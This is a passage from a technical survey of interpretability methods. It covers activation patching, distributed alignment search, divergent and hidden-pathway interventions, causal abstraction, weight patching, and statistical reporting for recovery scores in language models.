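Wu and colleagues' main example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. On input $x$, its three hidden units hold $x$, 0 and $x$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals $x$. The third unit carries the signal, so patching along it should count as genuine. Wu and colleagues removed that direction's null-space part, which left (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder from input 5 into input 1 raised the output from 1 to 1.8, only 20% of the full change to 5. This test therefore seems to reject a genuine direction.

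However, the 20% comes from using a direction shorter than 1, which the patching formula doesn't allow. If we rescale the remainder to length 1, the patch gives 5 and the genuine direction passes. The misleading direction, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, also passes, because removing its null-space part and rescaling leaves the same vector. The weakness this toy network reveals is that the test can't distinguish the two directions when there is only one output number.

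Wu and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that overlap with the null space is normal. A network's earlier layers determine the directions in which its states vary, and there is no reason for all of that variation to affect the next step. A large null-space component is therefore weak evidence, by itself, against a direction.

They also question the size of the MLP effect. The patch that removed 46.7% of the logit difference changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, while their own work with DAS has reached success rates of around 85%. They would have read 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component rarely decides the answer alone, and that three components with effects of this size would change it. This is a fair reason to look at logits, but many researchers would have discarded the clearest example in GPT-2 small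 because it changed so few answers.

Makelov and colleagues' second set of experiments, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, is more open to criticism. They found directions in MLPs that changed the model's answer from one city to another, even though patching the whole MLP state had almost no effect. But they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to produce one answer, and would probably fail on any other pair.

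The two groups agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the names experiment, a trained direction in the residual stream after layer 8 changed the answer 70% of the time, while a trained direction in the MLP changed it 4% of the time. They, too, concluded that the MLP holds almost no information about the order of the names.

Makelov and colleagues' central point still holds after the reply. Patching a trained direction can change the answer even at a component that, as a whole, contributes nothing to it. Their evidence that this often misleads researchers is much weaker. Comparing the result with a whole-vector patch is more useful than the null-space test because it doesn't require deciding which directions later components can read.

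### Why training favours oversized effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, made that comparison into a general check. They proved that the sum in the two-number example holds approximately for any vector, as long as the swap is small enough for a linear approximation. The effects of patching a state's perpendicular parts one at a time then add up to roughly the effect of patching the whole vector, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together move the answer in the opposite direction.

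DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more likely, so it rewards directions whose effect is larger than anything the network produces by itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the last token after the final block, where a whole-vector patch reproduces the other prompt's output exactly. For movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the trained direction moved the answer 3.0 times as far as switching the entire review. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

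They then changed only the training objective, so that it targeted the effect of switching the input instead of the largest possible effect. This removed most of the excess in fourteen models. At earlier layers, ordinary DAS had a larger effect than the whole-vector patch at most sites, including some where the whole-vector patch had no significant effect.

A higher score for a direction therefore doesn't mean it isolates the feature better. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine scores 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole vector. A modest excess like this may only reflect the training objective. An effect at a site where replacing the whole vector does nothing is a much stronger sign that the direction works by a route the network does not normally use.

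### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied the problem more broadly in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. (This is a different Grant from the one who led the robot study.) They call a patched state "divergent" if it lies outside the range of states that the network naturally produces for the given feature value.

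They first proved that swapping single coordinates must sometimes cause divergence. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$, both on the disc's edge, gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from its centre. They also proved the general result that every swap stays within the natural set only if the coordinates can take their values in any combination. A convex set meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

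The theorem also applies to block inputs. If we join the vectors at all positions into one long vector, restoring one position replaces a group of that vector's coordinates. Unless the vectors at different positions vary independently, which is hardly possible in a network that passes information between them, some restorations must produce combinations that never occur naturally. The theorem doesn't imply that most swaps will leave the natural set.

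Grant and colleagues also measured how far patched states diverge from natural ones in language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three methods. One adds the average difference between two classes to a state. Another replaces states with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe states with a few features. The third is a version of DAS. With all three, the patched states differed more from natural states than natural states differed from each other. None of these methods copies whole vectors, so we can't infer from these measurements how far a restored run departs from normal.

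Divergence is harmless when the unusual part of a state lies in the null space of everything that follows, because the network computes the same output with or without it. Divergence is "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the answer after the patch.

They give a small example with four-number states and two classes. The natural states for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The next layer has three units, and the network answers A if their outputs add up to more than 0. The third unit computes

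$$\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

which is 0 for all four natural states. To turn B into A, we add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now outputs 0.5 and the others output 0, so the network answers A entirely because of a unit that it never normally uses.

The second B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5). The third unit stays at 0, and the answer A comes from the first unit, which is also active for one of the natural A states. The same patch therefore uses a hidden pathway on one input and an ordinary unit on the other, a difference that an average success rate of 100% would not show.

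A patch may also seem harmless on the tested prompts but change the answer in other contexts. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing patches in varied contexts and reporting any divergence outside the null space. They also added a training term to DAS that pulls patched states towards natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. They warn, however, that a hidden pathway could still be active even with less divergence.

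Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A hidden pathway is a serious objection to the claim that the network normally computes its answer this way, but not to the weaker claim that a patch can control the answer.

### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches depend on hidden pathways, so methods for detecting these pathways are hard to test. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this by planting pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across all their experiments.

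Each planted unit switches on only when the value along one direction in a later layer exceeds its highest value in normal runs on the test prompts, so the units don't affect those runs. After a patch, Liu and Chen could switch the units off and see whether the answer changed back. If it did, the patch had worked through the planted units rather than the network's normal route.

The models chose between singular and plural verbs or between "he" and "she". Some pathways used new units or drove existing neurons beyond their usual range. Others spread their signal over 128 neurons, keeping each within its usual range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

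The table shows how well several checks identified the wrong-mechanism successes. Each figure is the probability that a check ranks a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks.

| Check | Some neurons outside their natural range | Every neuron within its natural range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the patched state to the nearest natural one | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
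| Mahalanobis distance at the patched site | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Limiting later neurons to their natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later states towards natural ones, then limiting neurons | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance to the nearest natural state was often worse than chance at distinguishing wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones, because the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to a natural state. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer by the normal route often takes a larger change.

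Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural states vary in each direction, was inconsistent. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses it to flag patches, and labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in scores. This threshold does little to separate patches that work by the network's normal route from those that don't, because successful patches usually have large effects either way.

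For the third check, Liu and Chen reran the patched network while keeping every later MLP neuron at the last position within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. If the preference for that answer mostly disappeared, the patch had depended on unusual activity. The check worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When all neurons stayed in range, it worked poorly except on GPT-2's verb task. First moving the later states towards similar natural ones helped on several models, but no check was reliable for pronouns in Qwen.

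When Liu and Chen trained DAS for the pronoun task with the planted out-of-range pathways present, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unusual later activity reduced that share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

### What this means for whole-vector restorations

Liu and Chen also looked for natural hidden pathways in the unmodified models. They counted successful patches in which unusual later activity contributed more preference for an answer than a normal run typically shows. They found none among whole-vector patches in any of the 11 model-task combinations, and the share was at most 0.8% for standard direction patches.

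The exceptions came from a restricted version of DAS that excluded the direction DAS had already found, along with the directions in which the states vary most. With one of these high-variance directions excluded, restricted DAS succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and none of these successes depended on unusual activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task did depend on it. All 59 came from patches at the last token in layer 20, where whole-vector patches again had no such successes. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because later layers may react to the limits on neurons and make the dependence look greater than it is.

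The zeros for whole-vector patches are reassuring, but the test can miss many successes that rely on the wrong mechanism. In the models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that didn't. It also didn't cover attention or any position except the last. Liu and Chen tried whole-vector patches in the planted models, but they combined all patch types in the detection results, so we don't know how often copying a whole vector activated a planted pathway.

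Restoring a whole block input rules out the mechanism in the two-number example, because it never splits the vector. But the restored run can still mix clean and corrupted vectors across positions. We can look for effects of this mixture by comparing later neurons in the restored run with the same neurons in the clean run. If some are active only in the restored run, we can hold them at their clean values and check whether the network still gives the same answer. We can also reduce the mixture by restoring more positions at the same boundary. Once every position is restored, the rest of the run is identical to the clean one.

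## Matching the claim to the test

Researchers use high recovery scores to argue that a vector contains a feature, that the network needs it, or even that the network follows a particular algorithm. Restoring a block input is a direct test only of whether the clean vector is enough to bring back the answer in the corrupted run. The table lists that claim with five others, roughly in order of strength.

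| Claim about a state | Test that would support it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It holds the difference between the inputs | Compare the clean and corrupted vectors at the site | The two vectors are identical |
| It is enough in this context | Restore it in the corrupted run | The answer stays corrupted |
| The network needs it | Corrupt it in the clean run | The answer survives intact |
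| This component wrote it | Hold the component's output at its corrupted value while its inputs are clean | The clean feature still reaches the site |
| It encodes this variable and not a correlate | Transplant it into other prompts, with matched controls | A control that keeps the variable fixed moves the answer just as much |
| The network follows this algorithm | Swap the state for each variable and compare the answers with the algorithm's predictions | Swaps often give answers that the algorithm does not predict |

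A state can pass one test and fail the test in the row above. For example, a state may be necessary but not sufficient.

A negative result counts against a claim only if the test could have come out positive. If a restoration fails, a simple check is to restore all positions at the same layer, which must bring the answer back. Transplants have no such guarantee, so a failed transplant is harder to interpret.

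### A head that repairs the answer without carrying the operation

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) examined how far evidence for the weaker claims also supports the claim about a specific variable. The experiments used three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of question, such as arithmetic and comparing dates. Quirke set the output of each attention head to zero and looked for heads whose removal hurt performance on one kind of question much more than on the others.

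One kind of question asked for clock times, such as the time three hours before or after 5:00. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, zeroing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to these questions by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 nats for any other kind. A simple classifier could also identify the kind of question from the selected heads' outputs.

Head 0 in layer 0 was the most selective of the five. After zeroing this head everywhere, Quirke restored its original outputs at the prompt positions, which repaired 0.82 of the damage. (The appendix gives this figure for the second half of the prompt.) Restoring them at the answer positions repaired only 0.06. The head matters mostly while the model processes the question, and we might guess that it passes information to later layers about whether to add or subtract.

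To test this, Quirke copied the head's outputs from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209 nats, which more than triples its probability. But in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338 nats. Distractors, including impossible times, also became more likely. The copied outputs carried broad information about the source prompt, but the experiment provides no evidence that they carried the operation.

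The repair score could not have shown this. Restoring the head's output over zeros puts back everything the head normally writes, whereas restoring it over a corrupted state changes only what differs between the clean and corrupted states. A repair of 0.82 therefore shows that something in the output matters, but that could be the operation or something else.

Other heads gave the same mismatch between repair and transfer:

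| Model and kind of question | Head | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Change in source answer after transfer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | layer 0, head 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | layer 8, head 11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | layer 6, head 4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | layer 25, head 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

Quirke ran two positive controls to check that this kind of intervention can move an operation. One used a function vector, a direction averaged from worked examples of a task. Adding it to Qwen's residual stream raised success on a comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt didn't state the task. When the prompt asked for the opposite comparison, the same vector had no effect. The second condition is more relevant because the prompts in the head transfers also stated their operation.

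For the other control, Quirke trained a two-layer transformer on addition and subtraction from three random seeds. All three networks learned the task perfectly, but only one formed a compact state that could override the requested operation. In that network, the intervention raised the rate of answers for the other operation from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the best random direction of the same size. We can't use the other two networks to judge whether the method works, since they may have had no such state to find.

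Neither control moved a head's output against an explicit instruction in a large model. Quirke therefore does not conclude that the models lack a portable state for the operation. The full set of transfer controls covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, using fixed templates and 25 questions of each type. The main transfers also tested only attention heads, not MLPs or the residual stream.

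Another reason for caution is that a head could carry part of the operation but be overridden by other heads, like the single recurrent layers that Zeng and colleagues transplanted. The time-arithmetic result is good evidence against this head's output being a switch between addition and subtraction, but much weaker evidence about whether a whole block input could be one.

### Comparing swaps with an algorithm

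To claim that a network follows an algorithm, we have to say which site in the network stands for which variable in the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* calls this mapping an alignment. A researcher then makes the same swap in both the network and the algorithm and checks whether their answers match. Mueller and colleagues treat each match as one piece of evidence for the proposed algorithm.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that match. Write $N$ for the network's answer, $A$ for the algorithm's answer, and $V$ for the variable aligned with site $f$. Over $n$ pairs of base and source inputs,

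$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\Big[N_{f \leftarrow f(\mathbf{s}_k)}(\mathbf{b}_k) = A_{V \leftarrow V(\mathbf{s}_k)}(\mathbf{b}_k)\Big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

*Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with a task on two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm first decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Take these inputs:

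- Base: triangle, triangle; triangle, square. Only the left pair matches, so the answer is "false".
- Source: square, triangle; triangle, triangle. Only the right pair matches, so the answer is again "false".

If we copy the source's result for the left pair into the base, neither pair matches and the algorithm outputs "true". A network that implements the algorithm must also output "true" when we swap the aligned state, even though it outputs "false" for each input on its own.

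Many random swaps are less demanding. With three equally common shapes, a pair matches a third of the time, so the base and source agree about the left pair in 5/9 of cases. In those cases the algorithm predicts no change, so if the network solves the task, a site with no effect will score 56%. A site that just holds the final answer will also score 56%. It helps to report accuracy separately for the swaps that should change the answer.

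*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory leaves open which interventions to evaluate, and the choice can greatly change the result. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) compared a network that classifies handwritten digits with smaller versions that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped a random selection of those units between two images in both networks. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best smaller version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. At 50%, its agreement fell to 68.9%.

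In the two-layer recall network, a swap of this kind would test induction more strictly than a restoration. With "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 F" as the base and "A 2 F 3 C 9 D 1 C" as the source, the answer to both is 9. The swap would copy the source's vectors at the 3 and the 9 into the base run at the input of layer 1. Under induction, these vectors hold "3, after F" and "9, after C", so the query F should retrieve 3. Under direct retrieval, the answer should stay 9, because the vectors at the keys and the query still come from the base run.

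Even perfect agreement covers only the sites and swaps that the researcher tried. In Mamba, for instance, swaps at block boundaries missed the intermediate step inside the block. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a stricter relation in which each mechanism of the algorithm must also correspond to a particular part of the network. The paper leaves open how often typical examples satisfy it.

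### When the map does the work

Distributed alignment search trains a linear map $\phi$ to new coordinates to find which part of a block input to swap. It makes the swap in those coordinates, then applies the inverse of $\phi$. The map could also be non-linear. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines a faithful interpretation relative to a particular alignment, so it matters which kinds of map we allow.

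Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that allowing any invertible map makes the test empty. Any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it, under these conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer gives different inputs different states.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible answer.
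- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Roughly, the proof works because a state that is unique to one input identifies that input. An unrestricted map can therefore do the algorithm's computation itself, including any variable the algorithm needs that the network never computes. After a swap, the inverse map can return a state from which the remaining layers produce whatever answer the algorithm predicts.

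The theorem assumes a network that can do the task, but the experiments included models that had learned nothing about language. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. The proposed variable was the order of the names. The maps reached 100% IIA on models with random weights.

Linear maps came close to perfect only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy followed the model's performance during training. This seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so they may learn part of the task themselves.

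The choice of map can also change where a variable appears to be. On a version of the equality task that uses vectors instead of shapes, linear maps did much worse in the third layer of a small network than in earlier layers, while flexible maps did nearly perfectly in all three. The linear result may only show where the two equalities stop being easy to separate linearly, not where the network stops using them.

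The theorem doesn't guarantee that a map trained on limited data will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible maps failed. Testing on new names is therefore a useful check on any trained map, as is repeating the experiment on a randomly initialised network. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the map case by case. Linear maps make sense if there is reason to think the network encodes the feature linearly. Otherwise researchers have to balance accuracy against complexity, with no principled way to do so.

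Plain block-input swaps avoid this problem because they copy the whole vector unchanged, with no trained map $\phi$ flexible enough to create agreement with an algorithm. But copying the whole vector swaps every variable at that position, and only the choice of prompts can separate them. Researchers can also fit their results to an algorithm by trying many layers, positions and prompts and reporting the best. This is a much weaker kind of fitting than training a map, and fresh data can expose it.

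### Carrying a feature and computing it

Patching a component that only passes a feature along can recover the answer as well as patching the component that computed it. Comparing block boundaries doesn't reliably separate the two cases either, because the block that brings a feature to a position may be relaying something that earlier layers computed.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose copying weights instead of activations. They start with a base model and a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions. They give both the same prompt, replace one component's weights in the base model with the fine-tuned ones, and let the patched model run normally. The score works like a recovery score, with the base model as the corrupted run and the fine-tuned model as the clean one.

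Suppose a model outputs $w_2 w_1 x$, where component 1 multiplies by $w_1$ and component 2 by $w_2$. Fine-tuning changes $w_1$ from 0 to 1 and leaves $w_2$ at 1. Copying component 2's activation from the fine-tuned model into the original recovers the whole fine-tuned output, even though fine-tuning did not change $w_2$. Copying weights instead recovers that output only if $w_1$ is copied.

Sun and colleagues compared copying activations with copying weights on six instructions, such as answering entirely in capital letters. They measured how closely a middle-to-late layer's state pointed in a direction associated with following the instruction. For the capitals instruction in Llama-3.2-3B, copying activations mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights picked out more neurons in the early layers.

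Removing a few of these heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the neurons are candidate sources of the signal and that the heads gather and route it. To check the connection between the two, they traced which neurons supply the 20 highest-ranked heads. An average of 35% of the traced neurons, across those heads and all six instructions, matched the ones that weight patching had found directly.

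This is evidence about what fine-tuning changed, which is a narrower question than where a model computes a feature. A component can be essential to the computation but score zero because its weights are the same in both models. For attention heads, Sun and colleagues replaced only the query and output matrices, so the score can miss changes in how a head computes its keys and values. Two changes that have an effect only in combination would also each score zero when replaced one at a time.

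The method needs two related models, which could be two checkpoints from one training run. For a recall network, we could copy weights from a checkpoint just after it learns the task into one from just before. With a single trained network, the best available test is still to hold a component's output at its corrupted value, as Hindupur and colleagues did.

### Sampling error and searching a grid

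If a restoration brings back the right answer in 60 of 64 pairs, the success rate is 94%, with an exact binomial 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 98%. If an intervention never succeeds in 32 trials, as when Quirke tried to switch the operation inside longer calculations, the interval's upper limit is still 10.9%.

These intervals assume that the pairs are independent and come from the population the claim is about. Sixty-four prompts built from two templates contain less information than 64 unrelated ones. For a claim about an architecture, the sample size is the number of trained networks, so adding prompts doesn't help. Even with ten independent networks, a result that holds in nine of them gives an interval of about 0.55 to 1.00.

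Searching makes the problem worse. A sweep over 24 layers and 15 positions has 360 cells. If none had any real effect, about 18 would pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate. If each cell's average recovery also had a standard error of 0.05, and the errors were independent, the largest of the 360 averages would typically be about 0.15 by chance. Errors in neighbouring cells are usually correlated, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

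The simplest remedy is to choose the cell on one set of pairs and measure its effect on another. If there are no fresh pairs, we can divide the permitted error rate by the number of cells, a Bonferroni correction. For a cell picked from 360 cells, with 60 successes in 64 pairs, the interval then widens to about 0.74 to 0.997. Cells whose results follow from the design need no correction.

Recovery scores are usually fractions, so the binomial calculation doesn't apply to them. Asiaee's framework treats the average score as a quantity to estimate over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. It first limits each score to the range from 0 to 1. For $n$ independent scores, with $n$ fixed in advance, the 95% margin of error is at most

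$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

This gives about ±0.17 for 64 pairs, and it takes 738 pairs to reach ±0.05.

Such a margin is no longer valid if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size at once. An efficient version uses imaginary bets. For each possible average $m$, a gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on whether the next score will be above or below $m$. If the true average is $m$, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. Once the gambler has 20 units, we can rule out $m$, however often we have checked.

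On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, Asiaee restored groups of 3 to 13 heads and found average recoveries between 0.959 and 0.972. For the 13-head group, the betting method needed 102 samples to establish that recovery was at least 0.90, while a simpler confidence sequence needed 1,875. Even the three-head group met the 0.90 threshold after 110 samples.

The framework also lets a researcher look for failures while the evaluation runs. Interventions that seem likely to fail can be tested more often, with each of those tests given less weight in the average to compensate. The evaluation still estimates the same quantity, but this doesn't always save time. In a small comparison on the digit network, a version that learned from earlier failures needed a median of 3,800 samples to certify a high score, against 1,217 for ordinary random sampling.

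Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 can also distort their average. If half the pairs score −0.2 and half score +0.2, the average is 0, but limiting the scores raises it to 0.1. This matters little for circuits that recover nearly everything. For weak sites, or components that suppress the answer, it is better to report the raw scores as well.

Asiaee states that the framework does not establish whether the chosen score measures the right thing. More data would have narrowed the interval around Quirke's 1.209 nats, but only the same-computation control showed that the increase was not specific to addition.

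### What to report

- **Claim:** the exact claim, and the result that would have counted against it.
- **Networks and prompts:** the model or number of trained networks, the templates, the number of pairs, and how many pairs the researcher discarded and why.
- **Site:** the layer counted as a block input, the position, and whether the swap covers the whole vector or only part of it.
- **Scores:** the clean, corrupted and restored values for both answers, with the recovery score beside them.
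- **Controls:** results for matched and random swaps, and a positive control for any claim that something is absent.
- **Algorithms:** the distribution of swaps and the accuracy on those that should change the answer. For a trained map, include results on new inputs and on a network with random weights.
- **Uncertainty:** an interval, the number of sites searched, whether the final figure comes from fresh pairs, and whether the researcher fixed the sample size in advance.
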